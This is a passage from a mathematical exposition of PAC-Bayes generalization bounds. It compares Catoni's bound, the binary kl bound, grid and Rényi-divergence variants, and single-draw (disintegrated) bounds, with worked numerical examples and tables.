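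The true error appears only inside kl, so the user has to find the largest p for which kl(E_Q[r], p) is at most the right side of the bound. This p has no closed formula, but kl is convex in p, so a numerical root-finder locates it easily. A second solution below the training error gives a lower limit on the true error. With a training error of 0.30 and the exact ξ(n), Germain and colleagues find that the true error lies between 0.233 and 0.373. Replacing ξ(n) with 2√n raises the upper limit to 0.374.

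The moment contributes a term of log(2√n), which is 4.1 for n = 1,000 and is noticeable when KL(Q,P) is small. For one hypothesis fixed in advance, with the same n, a training error of 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the kl bound on the true error is 0.256, which is worse than the 0.248 from Hoeffding's inequality.

### Catoni's function

Catoni chose his gap function so that the exponential moment would be at most 1. He starts from the exact exponential average of a coin flip, its Laplace transform. Suppose a fixed hypothesis h makes a mistake on one example with probability R(h). Let σ be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. For a positive number a,

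E[exp(−aσ)] = 1 − R(h) + R(h) e^(−a) = 1 − (1 − e^(−a)) R(h).

The training error is the average of n such independent terms. With a = λ/n, multiplying the n averages gives

E_S[exp(−λ r(h))] = ( 1 − (1 − e^(−λ/n)) R(h) )^n.

Catoni writes this with the function

Φ_a(p) = −(1/a) log( 1 − (1 − e^(−a)) p ),

which turns the right side into exp(−λ Φ_{λ/n}(R(h))). Since R(h) is not random, this factor can go inside the average over samples.

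*Catoni's lemma:* for every fixed hypothesis h and every λ,

E_S[ exp( λ( Φ_{λ/n}(R(h)) − r(h) ) ) ] ≤ 1.

For identically distributed examples and the usual classification loss, the two sides are equal. Catoni states an inequality because he allows independent examples from different distributions and defines R(h) as the average of their error probabilities. The logarithm is concave, so uneven probabilities can only lower the left side. The inequality also holds for other losses ℓ between 0 and 1, since convexity gives exp(−aℓ) ≤ 1 − (1 − e^(−a))ℓ. An earlier version of Catoni's work used an approximation, Bernstein's inequality, at this step, but he found that keeping the exact expression made the results simpler and tighter.

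For positive a, Φ_a is increasing and convex and maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. As a approaches 0, Φ_a(p) approaches p. Its inverse is

Φ_a⁻¹(q) = (1 − e^(−aq)) / (1 − e^(−a)).

We now substitute φ(h,S) = λ(Φ_{λ/n}(R(h)) − r(h)) into the general theorem. The lemma gives ξ ≤ 1, so the only term added to the KL divergence is log(1/δ). Because Φ is convex, Jensen's inequality lets us move the average over Q inside it. Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides then gives Theorem 1.2.6 of Catoni's monograph.

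*Catoni's bound:* for any λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

E_Q[R] ≤ ( 1 − exp( −( λ E_Q[r] + KL(Q,P) + log(1/δ) )/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) ).

Because 1 − e^(−x) ≤ x, a simpler and slightly higher limit is

E_Q[R] ≤ λ/( n(1 − e^(−λ/n)) ) × [ E_Q[r] + (KL(Q,P) + log(1/δ))/λ ].

The factor in front is close to 1 when λ is much smaller than n.

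For the fixed hypothesis of the first section (n = 1,000, training error 0.2, δ = 0.01), KL(Q,P) = 0. With λ = 234, the numerator of Catoni's limit is 1 − e^(−(46.8 + 4.6)/1,000) = 0.0501 and the denominator is 1 − e^(−0.234) = 0.2086, so the limit is 0.2402. The simpler version gives 0.246.

When the posterior makes no mistakes on the sample, λ E_Q[r] is 0 for every λ. The numerator then does not depend on λ, while the denominator rises towards 1 as λ grows. In the limit, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior with E_Q[r] = 0 satisfies

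E_Q[R] ≤ 1 − exp( −( KL(Q,P) + log(1/δ) )/n ).

A direct argument gives the same result. A hypothesis with true error R(h) makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − R(h))^n. So a variable that equals (1 − R(h))^(−n) when the hypothesis makes no mistakes, and 0 otherwise, has an average of exactly 1, which is all the general proof requires. In the running example, the limit is 0.0080, compared with 0.0121 from the kl bound and 0.078 from the McAllester-type bound.

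### The binary kl as the largest of Catoni's functions

Catoni's bound and the kl bound look unrelated, but their gap functions are closely connected. Write a = λ/n and

Δ_λ(q,p) = −log( 1 − (1 − e^(−a)) p ) − aq.

*Identity:* if q ≤ p, the supremum of Δ_λ(q,p) over all λ > 0 is kl(q,p). Multiplying by n,

n kl(q,p) = sup over λ > 0 of λ( Φ_{λ/n}(p) − q ).

To prove it for 0 < q < p < 1, differentiate Δ_λ with respect to a. The derivative is

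p e^(−a) / (1 − p + p e^(−a)) − q.

It starts at p − q when a = 0 and falls steadily towards −q, so it crosses 0 once, at the maximum. Solving for a gives

e^(−a) = q(1 − p) / ( p(1 − q) ).

At this point 1 − (1 − e^(−a))p simplifies to (1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore

Δ_λ(q,p) = log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) + q log( q(1 − p)/(p(1 − q)) ).

Collecting the terms gives q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is kl(q,p). If q = 0, the derivative stays positive, so Δ_λ rises towards −log(1 − p) = kl(0,p) as λ → ∞. If q = p, both sides of the identity are 0.

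Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive the identity by applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to two coin-flip distributions rather than two distributions over hypotheses. They credit Germain and colleagues with observing it earlier, in 2009.

For a fixed λ, then, Catoni's gap function is never steeper than the binary kl, but its exponential moment is at most 1 where that of the kl is at least √n. If a user could always have the best λ for the data at hand, Catoni's bound would become

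kl( E_Q[r], E_Q[R] ) ≤ (1/n) [ KL(Q,P) + log(1/δ) ].

Taking the supremum over λ for each sample would give the kl bound without its log(2√n) term, but the proof requires λ to be fixed before the sample is drawn. With the supremum, the exponential being averaged becomes exp(n kl(r(h), R(h))) whenever the training error r(h) is below the true error R(h), and its average is no longer bounded by 1.

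### When each bound is tighter

The identity also gives short proofs of two inequalities that compare the bounds. Hoeffding's lemma states that −log(1 − (1 − e^(−a))p) is at least ap − a²/8. Hence

Δ_λ(q,p) ≥ a(p − q) − a²/8.

The right side is largest at a = 4(p − q), where it equals 2(p − q)². Since kl(q,p) is the supremum of the left side, it is at least 2(p − q)², which is Pinsker's inequality. The same estimate shows that, for any λ, Catoni's bound is at least as tight as the bound with λ/(8n) from the previous section.

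For small error rates a different estimate works better. Since −log(1 − x) ≥ x and 1 − e^(−a) ≥ a − a²/2,

Δ_λ(q,p) ≥ a(p − q) − a²p/2,

and the best a, which is (p − q)/p, gives the refined form of Pinsker's inequality,

kl(q,p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p) for q < p.

The refined form is the stronger of the two when 1/(2p) exceeds 2, that is, when the true error p is below 0.25.

Write ε for the right side of the kl bound, (KL(Q,P) + log(2√n/δ))/n. Plain Pinsker turns the kl bound into the McAllester-type bound, with margin √(ε/2). Refined Pinsker gives an inequality with p on both sides, and solving it produces a bound that Rivasplata and colleagues quote from their earlier work:

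E_Q[R] ≤ ( √( E_Q[r] + ε/2 ) + √(ε/2) )².

In the running example ε is 0.0121, and the limits on the true error are as follows.

| Training error | Plain Pinsker (McAllester type) | Refined Pinsker | Binary kl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.178 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| 0.30 | 0.378 | 0.398 | 0.374 |

The first two limits both equal 0.25 at a training error of about 0.172, where they cross. The kl bound is the lowest in every row because the other two are weaker forms of it. At a training error of 0.30 it is only slightly lower than the plain Pinsker limit, but at 0 it is less than a sixth of the Pinsker limit.

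The bounds also improve at different rates with more data. At a training error of 0, the refined bound is exactly 2ε and the kl bound is 1 − e^(−ε), which is just under ε. Both therefore fall roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the McAllester-type bound falls in proportion to 1/√n. A user who wants a numerical bound has little reason to use either Pinsker form, since a computer can invert kl in no noticeable time. The explicit forms are more useful for seeing how the terms trade off, and for training, where an optimiser needs a formula it can differentiate.

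### What a wrong λ costs

Whether Catoni's bound beats the kl bound depends on how well the user guesses λ. With a training error of 0.10, the running example gives these values:

| λ | Catoni's bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1874 |
| 200 | 0.1523 |
| 400 | 0.1421 |
| 800 | 0.1530 |
| 1,600 | 0.1938 |

The best λ is about 399. Catoni's bound is lower than the kl bound of 0.1531 for any λ between roughly 200 and 800, so a user can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and still get a slightly lower bound.

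This tolerance shrinks as the KL divergence grows. Suppose n = 60,000 and KL(Q,P) = 5,000, again with a training error of 0.10. The log(2√n) term is now 6.2, which is negligible beside 5,000. With the best λ, Catoni's bound is 0.2633, barely below the kl bound of 0.2634. If λ is more than about 4% from its best value, Catoni's bound is higher than the kl bound, so the kl bound is the sensible default here.

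To choose λ beforehand, Catoni gives an approximate formula. Leaving aside a factor for the spacing of his grid, it is

λ ≈ √( 2n(KL(Q,P) + log(1/δ)) / (E_Q[r](1 − E_Q[r])) ).

In the first example this comes to 422, which gives a bound of 0.1422. But the formula contains the training error and the KL divergence, which both depend on the sample. The user can insert guesses for them, perhaps from a similar problem, but inserting the observed values requires loosening the bound to account for the choice.

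For one hypothesis fixed in advance there is nothing to pay, and Catoni was entitled to use the best λ in his illustration. Let λ* be the value that maximises

Φ_{λ/n}(R(h)) − log(1/δ)/λ.

The λ* that maximizes the lower bound on the training error depends on R(h), which is unknown but not random, so λ* does not change with the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error is at least the bound's value at λ*, and so at least its value at every other λ. The user can therefore search for the best λ after seeing r(h). The argument does not carry over to a learned posterior, because the corresponding λ* would depend on KL(Q,P) and E_Q[R], which vary with the sample.

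### Searching over a grid

A user who cannot guess λ can list several values beforehand and divide δ among them. With five values and equal shares, log(1/δ) becomes log(5/δ), an increase of 1.6. If the list is 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, the running example with a training error of 0.10 gives a bound of 0.1468 at λ = 400. This is above the 0.1421 that a single correct guess would give, but below the kl bound.

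Catoni's infinite grid consists of the powers α^k of some number α > 1, with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. He leaves out values of λ below 1 because they give a limit above 1 whenever δ is at most 1/e. He assigns α^k the share δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)), and these shares add up to δ. The union bound then gives the first part of his Theorem 1.2.8.

*Catoni's bound over a grid:* with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q and every k satisfy

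E_Q[R] ≤ ( 1 − exp( −( α^k E_Q[r] + KL(Q,P) + log(1/δ) + log((k + 1)(k + 2)) )/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−α^k/n) ).

The user computes the right side for each k and keeps the lowest. The added term grows slowly, since it is about twice the logarithm of k, and k grows with the logarithm of λ. But the term is not small. With α = 2, the best grid point in the example is λ = 512, where k = 9 and the added term is log 110 = 4.7. The resulting limit, 0.1545, is slightly worse than the kl bound. With a million examples, the grid can give the lower limit, because log(2√n) in the kl bound is then 7.6, while λ = 262,144 adds only 5.9.

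Catoni also extends the result to values of λ between the grid points. Every λ above 1 has a grid point between λ/α and λ, and rounding down to it multiplies the complexity terms by at most α. An α close to 1 keeps this factor small but makes the grid denser, so k and the added logarithm are larger for the same λ. For someone who only needs a numerical bound, it is better to evaluate the bound directly at the grid points.

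A finite grid adds a smaller term. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe an older grid of the powers of e between 1 and n, which adds about log(1 + log n), or 2.1 for n = 1,000. They object that a grid has to be designed for each case, and that the best λ may lie outside it.

Their alternative is to divide up the possible values of KL(Q,P) instead. If KL(Q,P) lies between k − 1 and k, replacing it by k costs at most 1 and leaves a bound whose best λ no longer depends on the data. There are n such cases with KL(Q,P) at most n, and a union bound over them adds log n. For losses between 0 and 1 the result is

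E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + √( (KL(Q,P) + log(en/δ)) / (2n) ).

The added log(en) is 7.9 for n = 1,000, so this bound is weaker than the McAllester-type bound. The method is meant for unbounded losses, where the binary kl is not available.

### A version that holds for every λ

The identity for the binary kl gives another way to let λ be chosen after seeing the data. On any sample where the kl bound holds, kl(E_Q[r], E_Q[R]) is at most ε. When the training error is below the true error, each of Catoni's gap functions is at most the kl, so they are all at most ε, whatever the value of λ. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state this result as a separate bound.

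*Catoni's bound for all λ at once:* with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q and every λ > 0 satisfy

E_Q[R] ≤ ( 1 − exp( −( λ E_Q[r] + KL(Q,P) + log(2√n/δ) )/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) ).

The only change from the original is that log(2√n/δ) replaces log(1/δ). In exchange, the user may choose λ after seeing the data, with no grid. The limits for a training error of 0.10 are now:

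| Treatment of λ | Added to KL(Q,P) + log(1/δ) | Limit on true error |
|---|---|---|
| One value, guessed correctly | 0 | 0.142 |
| Five values listed beforehand | 1.6 | 0.147 |
| All λ at once | 4.1 | 0.153 |
| Catoni's grid of powers of 2 | 4.7 | 0.154 |

The bound that holds for all λ at once gives the same value as the kl bound, because minimising its right side over λ undoes the supremum in the identity and returns the kl bound exactly.

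This version makes it easier to find a posterior. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, note that the kl bound is hard to minimise directly, because it isn't convex in the posterior and has no explicit formula in terms of the training error and KL divergence. For any fixed λ, however, the version above is smallest at the Gibbs posterior. The posterior that minimises the kl bound is therefore also a Gibbs posterior, with a λ that depends on the sample. A user can search for it by alternately updating the posterior for the current λ and λ for the current posterior. The bound is not convex in λ, so this procedure may miss the best value.

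Replacing 1 − e^(−x) by x in the numerator gives a bound that is linear in the training error and the KL divergence. With γ = 1/(1 − e^(−λ/n)), every γ > 1 satisfies

E_Q[R] ≤ γ log( γ/(γ − 1) ) E_Q[r] + γε.

At γ = 2, the bound multiplies the training error by 1.39 and ε by 2. An earlier linear bound from Thiemann et al. (2017) multiplies both by 2 at its corresponding setting. When the training error is 0, the bound approaches ε as γ approaches 1.

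One more approximation removes γ. For x ≥ 1, log x is at most (x − 1/x)/2, so the factor on the training error is at most 1 + 1/(2(γ − 1)). The best γ then gives

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + ε + √( 2 E_Q[r] ε ).

This bound is always at least as tight as the one from refined Pinsker, which has an extra ε² under the square root. At a training error of 0.10, it is only slightly lower, at 0.161 instead of 0.163, and the kl bound is lower still, at 0.153. At a training error of 0, the bound halves from 2ε to ε.

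## Proving the bound for one drawn hypothesis

The disintegrated form bounds the true error of one hypothesis that the user draws from the posterior and keeps. Its proof reuses the gap functions and exponential moments of the previous section.

The user fixes a learning rule in advance and draws h from the resulting posterior Q_S. The probabilities below are over the pair (S,h), and E without a subscript is the expectation over the same pair.

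### One variable behind both forms

Rivasplata and colleagues prove both forms with a single random variable,

D = φ(h,S) − log (dQ_S/dP)(h),

which is the gap at the drawn hypothesis minus the log-density ratio there. For a fixed sample, exp(D) is exp(φ(h,S)) divided by the density ratio. An average under Q_S weights each hypothesis by its probability under Q_S, and dividing by the density ratio turns this weight back into the one under P. Hence

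E_{Q_S}[exp(D)] = E_P[exp(φ(h,S))] = M(S),

and averaging over samples gives E[exp(D)] = ξ.

The Donsker–Varadhan example can serve as a numerical check. It has two equally weighted hypotheses, with φ equal to 0 on the first and 2 on the second. If Q_S = (0.2, 0.8), then exp(D) is 1 × 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 on the first hypothesis and e² × 0.5/0.8 = 4.62 on the second. The average under Q_S is 4.19, the same as the prior average (1 + e²)/2. If Q_S gives zero probability to hypotheses that P allows, the average leaves them out and is below M(S), so the upper bound still holds.

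*Basic PAC-Bayes inequality:* fix a prior P, a learning rule, a measurable function φ and a δ between 0 and 1.

(i) With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample S and the draw of h from Q_S,

φ(h,S) ≤ log (dQ_S/dP)(h) + log(ξ/δ).

(ii) With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample S,

E_{Q_S}[φ(h,S)] ≤ KL(Q_S,P) + log(ξ/δ).

For part (i), Markov's inequality shows that exp(D) is at most ξ/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms and moving the log-density ratio to the right-hand side gives the result.

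Part (ii) is the expectation form, and its proof applies Jensen's inequality before Markov's. For a fixed sample, the average of D under Q_S is E_{Q_S}[φ(h,S)] − KL(Q_S,P). By Jensen's inequality, this average is at most log E_{Q_S}[exp(D)], and so at most log M(S). Markov's inequality then bounds M(S) by ξ/δ, as before.

Part (i) needs neither Jensen's inequality nor a convex gap function. The expectation form uses convexity to bound the gap between the average errors by the average gap, but in part (i) r(h) and R(h) are already the errors of a single hypothesis. Convexity may still help to bound ξ, as it does in Maurer's argument for losses between 0 and 1.

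The user has to fix the learning rule for part (i) because the pairs (S,h) on which part (i) fails depend on the rule. They depend on it because D, unlike M(S), contains the posterior.

As in the expectation form, the usual assumptions about the prior, the loss and the data matter only for bounding ξ.

### The kl and Catoni versions

With φ(h,S) = n kl(r(h), R(h)), the exponential moment is at most 2√n, as in the previous section.

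*Single-draw kl bound:* with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

kl( r(h), R(h) ) ≤ (1/n) [ log (dQ_S/dP)(h) + log(2√n/δ) ].

With φ(h,S) = λ(Φ_{λ/n}(R(h)) − r(h)), the moment is at most 1, and applying the inverse of Φ gives Theorem 1.2.7 of Catoni's monograph.

*Catoni's single-draw bound:* for any λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

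R(h) ≤ ( 1 − exp( −( λ r(h) + log (dQ_S/dP)(h) + log(1/δ) )/n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−λ/n) ).

Both differ from their expectation forms only in that r(h), R(h) and the log-density ratio replace their averages under Q. Here are the limits for n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and a drawn hypothesis with a training error of 0.10:

| Log-density ratio at h | kl bound | Catoni's bound, λ = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.133 |
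| 5 | 0.153 | 0.142 |
| 8 | 0.160 | 0.151 |

The middle row repeats the values of the expectation form for KL(Q,P) = 5.

A single posterior can easily produce all three rows. Let the prior and posterior be Gaussians with the same variance σ² in every direction, centred at v and w. The drawn hypothesis is h = w + u, where u is the random noise, and the log-density ratio is

( ‖w + u − v‖² − ‖u‖² ) / (2σ²) = ‖w − v‖²/(2σ²) + u·(w − v)/σ².

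The first term on the right is KL(Q,P). The second is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2 KL(Q,P)). When the divergence is 5, the standard deviation is 3.2, so about two thirds of the draws have a log-density ratio between 1.8 and 8.2.

The log-density ratio can also be negative, when the posterior gives the drawn hypothesis less weight than the prior did. If it is below −log(2√n/δ), which is −7.1 here, the right side of the kl bound is negative and the bound is false. The set of hypotheses where dQ/dP is at most t has a probability under Q of at most t times its probability under P, so the chance of drawing one of them is at most t. For a log-density ratio below −7.1, this chance is less than one in a thousand, and the failure probability δ already includes it.

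The rules for λ are the same as before. Catoni notes that his grid argument applies to the single-draw bound too. The bound that holds for all λ at once also has a single-draw version, because it follows from the kl bound by algebra alone. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive single-draw versions of their other PAC-Bayes bounds, including those for unbounded losses.

### Catoni's theorem and the Gibbs posterior

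Catoni's 2007 proof uses the argument of part (i) with his particular φ. He averages his lemma over the prior, rewrites the result as an average under the posterior by subtracting the log-density ratio in the exponent, and applies Markov's inequality. He remarks that the log-density ratio "appears as a disintegrated version of the divergence", and later authors use "disintegrated" for the whole family of bounds.

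The two forms agree most closely for the Gibbs posterior, whose density relative to the prior is exp(−λ r(h))/Z. Its log-density ratio is −λ r(h) − log Z, so

λ r(h) + log (dQ_S/dP)(h) = −log Z

for every h. The right side of the single-draw bound is therefore the same whichever hypothesis the user draws, and it equals the right side of the expectation form. The earlier example with four equally weighted hypotheses and λ = 10 shows how the terms cancel:

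| Training error r(h) | Probability under the Gibbs posterior | Log-density ratio | λ r(h) + log-density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.644 | 0.946 | 1.946 |
| 0.20 | 0.237 | −0.054 | 1.946 |
| 0.30 | 0.087 | −1.054 | 1.946 |
| 0.40 | 0.032 | −2.054 | 1.946 |

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the true error is 0.495 for all four.

With a larger λ of 20, the constant limit is 0.314, even for the hypothesis that makes mistakes on 40% of the sample. The bound is probably false for that hypothesis, but the Gibbs posterior now draws it only 0.2% of the time, well within the 5% that δ allows. A user who does draw it should not rely on the 0.314.

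### Occam's hammer

*Occam's Hammer* (Blanchard and Fleuret, 2007) reached a single-draw kl bound by a different route. The title refers to the paper's extension of the weighted union bound, also known as Occam's razor, to randomised rules. Blanchard and Fleuret credit earlier single-draw results to Catoni and to Jean-Yves Audibert, who used a Bernstein-type inequality instead of the binary kl.

The argument starts from any bound that holds for one fixed hypothesis with a failure probability the user can set. The weighted union bound gives each h the failure probability δP(h). For a randomised rule, the proof needs a failure probability slightly smaller than the natural choice of δ/q, where q is the density ratio dQ_S/dP at h. Dividing by q gives the most cautious bounds to the hypotheses the rule favours most.

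Suppose h gets the failure probability δβ(1/q) for some increasing function β. The chance that the drawn hypothesis breaks its own bound is the average, over samples and over h drawn from the prior, of q times an indicator of failure. In their preprint, Blanchard and Fleuret write q as the integral of 1/y² over all y ≥ 1/q. For a given y, only hypotheses with 1/q ≤ y contribute, and their failure probabilities are at most δβ(y). The total chance of failure is therefore at most

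δ ∫ β(y)/y² dy, with y running from 0 upwards.

The natural choice β(y) = y makes this integral infinite. Blanchard and Fleuret raise the exponent, taking β(y) = y^(1 + 1/k)/(k + 1) for y ≤ 1 and β(y) = 1/(k + 1) for y > 1, where k is any positive number, which makes the integral exactly 1. For a fixed h, the Chernoff bound limits the probability that r(h) < R(h) and kl(r(h), R(h)) ≥ x to exp(−nx). Combining this bound with their choice of β gives their result.

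*Blanchard and Fleuret's bound:* for any k > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw, either r(h) ≥ R(h) or

kl( r(h), R(h) ) ≤ (1/n) [ (1 + 1/k) log₊ (dQ_S/dP)(h) + log((k + 1)/δ) ],

where log₊ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by 0.

For n = 1,000, δ = 0.05, k = 6 and a log-density ratio of 5, the bracket in Blanchard and Fleuret's bound is 10.8, compared with 12.1 in the single-draw kl bound above. With this k, Blanchard and Fleuret's bound is tighter for log-density ratios between about −2 and 13. For large ratios, the factor 1 + 1/k adds too much to the bracket unless k is also large, and a large k raises log(k + 1).

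Blanchard and Fleuret's approach has the advantage of keeping the bound for a fixed hypothesis as a separate component, so a user could replace the Chernoff bound with the exact binomial tail, the tightest bound available for a single error rate. They also recover an expectation form from their single-draw bound by adding 3.5 + 1/(2k) inside the bracket.

Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, describe the inequality of Rivasplata and colleagues as more general than both 2007 results. It contains Catoni's theorem exactly, and it comes close to Blanchard and Fleuret's with the right φ. Let φ be n kl(r(h), R(h)) × k/(k + 1) when r(h) < R(h), and 0 otherwise. By the Chernoff bound, exp(n kl) exceeds any t ≥ 1 with probability at most 1/t, and integrating this tail gives ξ ≤ k + 1. Part (i) then yields

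n kl( r(h), R(h) ) ≤ (1 + 1/k) [ log (dQ_S/dP)(h) + log((k + 1)/δ) ].

When the log-density ratio is positive, the bound is looser only because the factor 1 + 1/k now also multiplies the second logarithm. In the example with k = 6, this raises the right side from 10.8 to 11.6.

### Putting all the weight on one hypothesis

Most learning algorithms return a single hypothesis without drawing anything at random, so their posterior is a point mass on that hypothesis. On a finite set of hypotheses, the log-density ratio at the output h is then log(1/P(h)), and part (i) becomes the weighted union bound.

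To recover that bound exactly, we can use the freedom to choose any φ. Give each hypothesis its own λ,

λ_h = √( 8n log(1/(δP(h))) ),

which the user can calculate before seeing the sample, and let

φ(h,S) = λ_h (R(h) − r(h)) − λ_h²/(8n).

By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of exp(φ) over samples is at most 1 for every h, so ξ ≤ 1. Part (i) gives

R(h) − r(h) ≤ λ_h/(8n) + log(1/(δP(h)))/λ_h = √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

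This guarantee holds for the output of one learning rule, whereas the weighted union bound covers every hypothesis at once. Blanchard and Fleuret note that the two statements are equivalent. One possible rule returns a hypothesis whose bound is false on the given sample, if one exists. No learner could follow this rule without knowing the true errors, but the theorem still covers it. The rule therefore returns a hypothesis with a false bound on at most a fraction δ of samples, so on all other samples every hypothesis satisfies its bound.

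Under a continuous prior, log(1/P(h)) is infinite here too, so the bound gives no guarantee for the output of a deterministic algorithm. The guarantee covers a single hypothesis rather than an average, but that hypothesis must be drawn at random.

For a neural network, the bound applies to the weights after the user has added noise to them, not to the weights at the centre of the posterior. The user then keeps the drawn network for every prediction, so no more randomness is needed. Bastian and colleagues apply the same idea to majority votes. Each of their hypotheses is a whole vote, described by a list of weights that add up to 1. They learn a distribution over such lists, draw one list, and use the resulting vote as a deterministic classifier.

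### A penalty that does not vary with the draw

In the Gaussian example, the log-density ratio depends on the noise u. This causes trouble when an algorithm trains a network by minimising the single-draw bound itself. At each step the algorithm draws new noise and follows the gradient of the bound with respect to w. The gradient of the log-density ratio is

(w − v + u)/σ².

With d weights, the noise u has length about σ√d, and w − v has length σ√(2 KL(Q,P)). For a million weights and a KL divergence of 50, the noise is about 100 times as long as the part of the gradient that points away from the prior. The noise dominates every individual step, although it averages out over many steps. Viallard and colleagues blame this sampled noise for the instability they found when training on such bounds.

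Their alternative replaces the log-density ratio by a Rényi divergence, which for a number α > 1 is

D_α(Q,P) = (1/(α − 1)) log E_P[ (dQ/dP)^α ].

The Rényi divergence approaches KL(Q,P) as α approaches 1 and never decreases as α grows. For the two Gaussians, it equals α times the KL divergence. At α = 2 it is ‖w − v‖²/σ², which does not depend on the sampled noise.

*Rényi bound for one draw:* fix a prior, a learning rule, a function φ and α > 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

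φ(h,S) ≤ D_α(Q_S,P) + log ξ + ((2α − 1)/(α − 1)) log(2/δ).

Viallard and colleagues state the theorem with a positive function in place of exp(φ). Their version has an exponent α/(α − 1), which the form above absorbs into φ. The proof applies Markov's inequality twice, with failure probability δ/2 each time, and uses Hölder's inequality between the two applications.

Let Y(h) = exp( φ(h,S)(α − 1)/α ). For a fixed sample, Markov's inequality over the draw gives Y(h) ≤ (2/δ) E_{Q_S}[Y] with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The average under Q_S equals the average of (dQ_S/dP) × Y under P, and Hölder's inequality separates the two factors:

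E_P[ (dQ_S/dP) Y ] ≤ ( E_P[(dQ_S/dP)^α] )^(1/α) × ( E_P[Y^(α/(α − 1))] )^((α − 1)/α).

Since Y^(α/(α − 1)) is exp(φ(h,S)), the last average is M(S). Taking logarithms and multiplying by α/(α − 1) gives

φ(h,S) ≤ D_α(Q_S,P) + log M(S) + (α/(α − 1)) log(2/δ).

A second use of Markov's inequality, this time over samples, replaces M(S) by 2ξ/δ.

For a given sample, every draw now has the same penalty. The user knows it before drawing, and during training its gradient always points directly away from the prior. The disadvantage is a larger bound. With α = 2 and φ = n kl(r(h), R(h)), it is

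kl( r(h), R(h) ) ≤ (1/n) [ D_2(Q_S,P) + log(16√n/δ³) ].

The confidence term is 3 log(2/δ), compared with log(1/δ) in the single-draw kl bound. For δ = 0.05, this is 11.1 instead of 3.0. Viallard and colleagues consider a difference of this order acceptable because it is divided by the sample size, which reduces it to about 0.002 for 5,000 examples.

Changing the divergence can matter much more. The next table again uses Gaussians, a training error of 0.10 and δ = 0.05. It also uses a draw at which the log-density ratio equals the KL divergence.

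| Sample size and KL divergence | Log-density ratio | Rényi, α = 2 | Rényi, best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1,000, KL = 5 | 0.153 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| n = 60,000, KL = 5,000 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.269 |

In the second row, α = 2 doubles a penalty of 5,000. But α doesn't have to be 2. For Gaussians, the terms of the bound that depend on α are smallest at

α = 1 + √( log(2/δ)/KL(Q,P) ),

which is 1.86 in the first row and 1.027 in the second. The best α depends on the KL divergence, so the user has to guess it beforehand or divide δ among several values, as with λ. Even at the best α some extra cost remains, because one fixed penalty has to be large enough for nearly all draws, including those with an unusually high log-density ratio.

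As α goes to infinity, D_α approaches the logarithm of the largest value of dQ/dP. This limit is infinite when Q and P are Gaussians with the same variance but different centres.

Viallard and colleagues also give a version with a free parameter that the user can tune after seeing the data. At the parameter's best value, this version equals the bound with α = 2, so it makes training more flexible but does not tighten the bound.

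*Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) notes that the log-density ratio depends only on the drawn hypothesis and the sample, while the Rényi divergence depends on the whole set of hypotheses. The average in the Rényi divergence may be hard to compute for posteriors more complicated than a Gaussian.

A user can also combine the two approaches by training with a noise-free penalty, such as the KL or Rényi divergence, then drawing one hypothesis and evaluating the bound with the log-density ratio at that draw. This is valid because part (i) holds for any learning rule fixed in advance.

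## What each form guarantees

When the gap function is the binary kl, the two forms of the bound look almost the same, but they differ in what is random, which posteriors they cover and which predictor they certify.

| | Expectation form | Single-draw form |
|---|---|---|
| The kl bound | kl( E_Q[r], E_Q[R] ) ≤ (1/n) [ KL(Q,P) + log(2√n/δ) ] | kl( r(h), R(h) ) ≤ (1/n) [ log (dQ_S/dP)(h) + log(2√n/δ) ] |
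| What can go wrong with probability δ | An unrepresentative sample | An unrepresentative sample or an unlucky draw |
| Posteriors covered | All of them at once | The output of one learning rule |
| Error that the bound limits | The average of R(h) under Q | R(h) for the drawn h |
| Predictor | Draws a new hypothesis for every input | Keeps one drawn hypothesis |
| Penalty | KL(Q,P), the same for every draw | The log-density ratio, which varies with the draw |

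### A new hypothesis for every test case, or one for all of them

Catoni explains the difference between the two guarantees by considering a large number of test cases. Drawing a new hypothesis for each case gives the average true error, while drawing a single hypothesis h and using it for every case gives the true error of h, R(h).

In the four-hypothesis example of the first section, the posterior had weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on hypotheses with true errors 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. Whether we draw a new hypothesis for each test case or draw one and keep it throughout, the probability of a mistake on any single case is 0.16, so we expect 160 mistakes on average over 1,000 cases. With a new draw each time, the number of mistakes has a standard deviation of about 12, so it is nearly always between 125 and 195. With one hypothesis kept throughout, the number is about 100 if the draw was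 h₁ and about 400 if it was h₄.

A manufacturer who installs a separately drawn classifier in each of many devices needs both forms of the bound. The expectation form limits the error rate across all the devices together. The single-draw form applies to the classifier in one device, which is the one that device's owner cares about. Neither form directly covers a majority vote over the posterior or a network with the posterior's mean weights.

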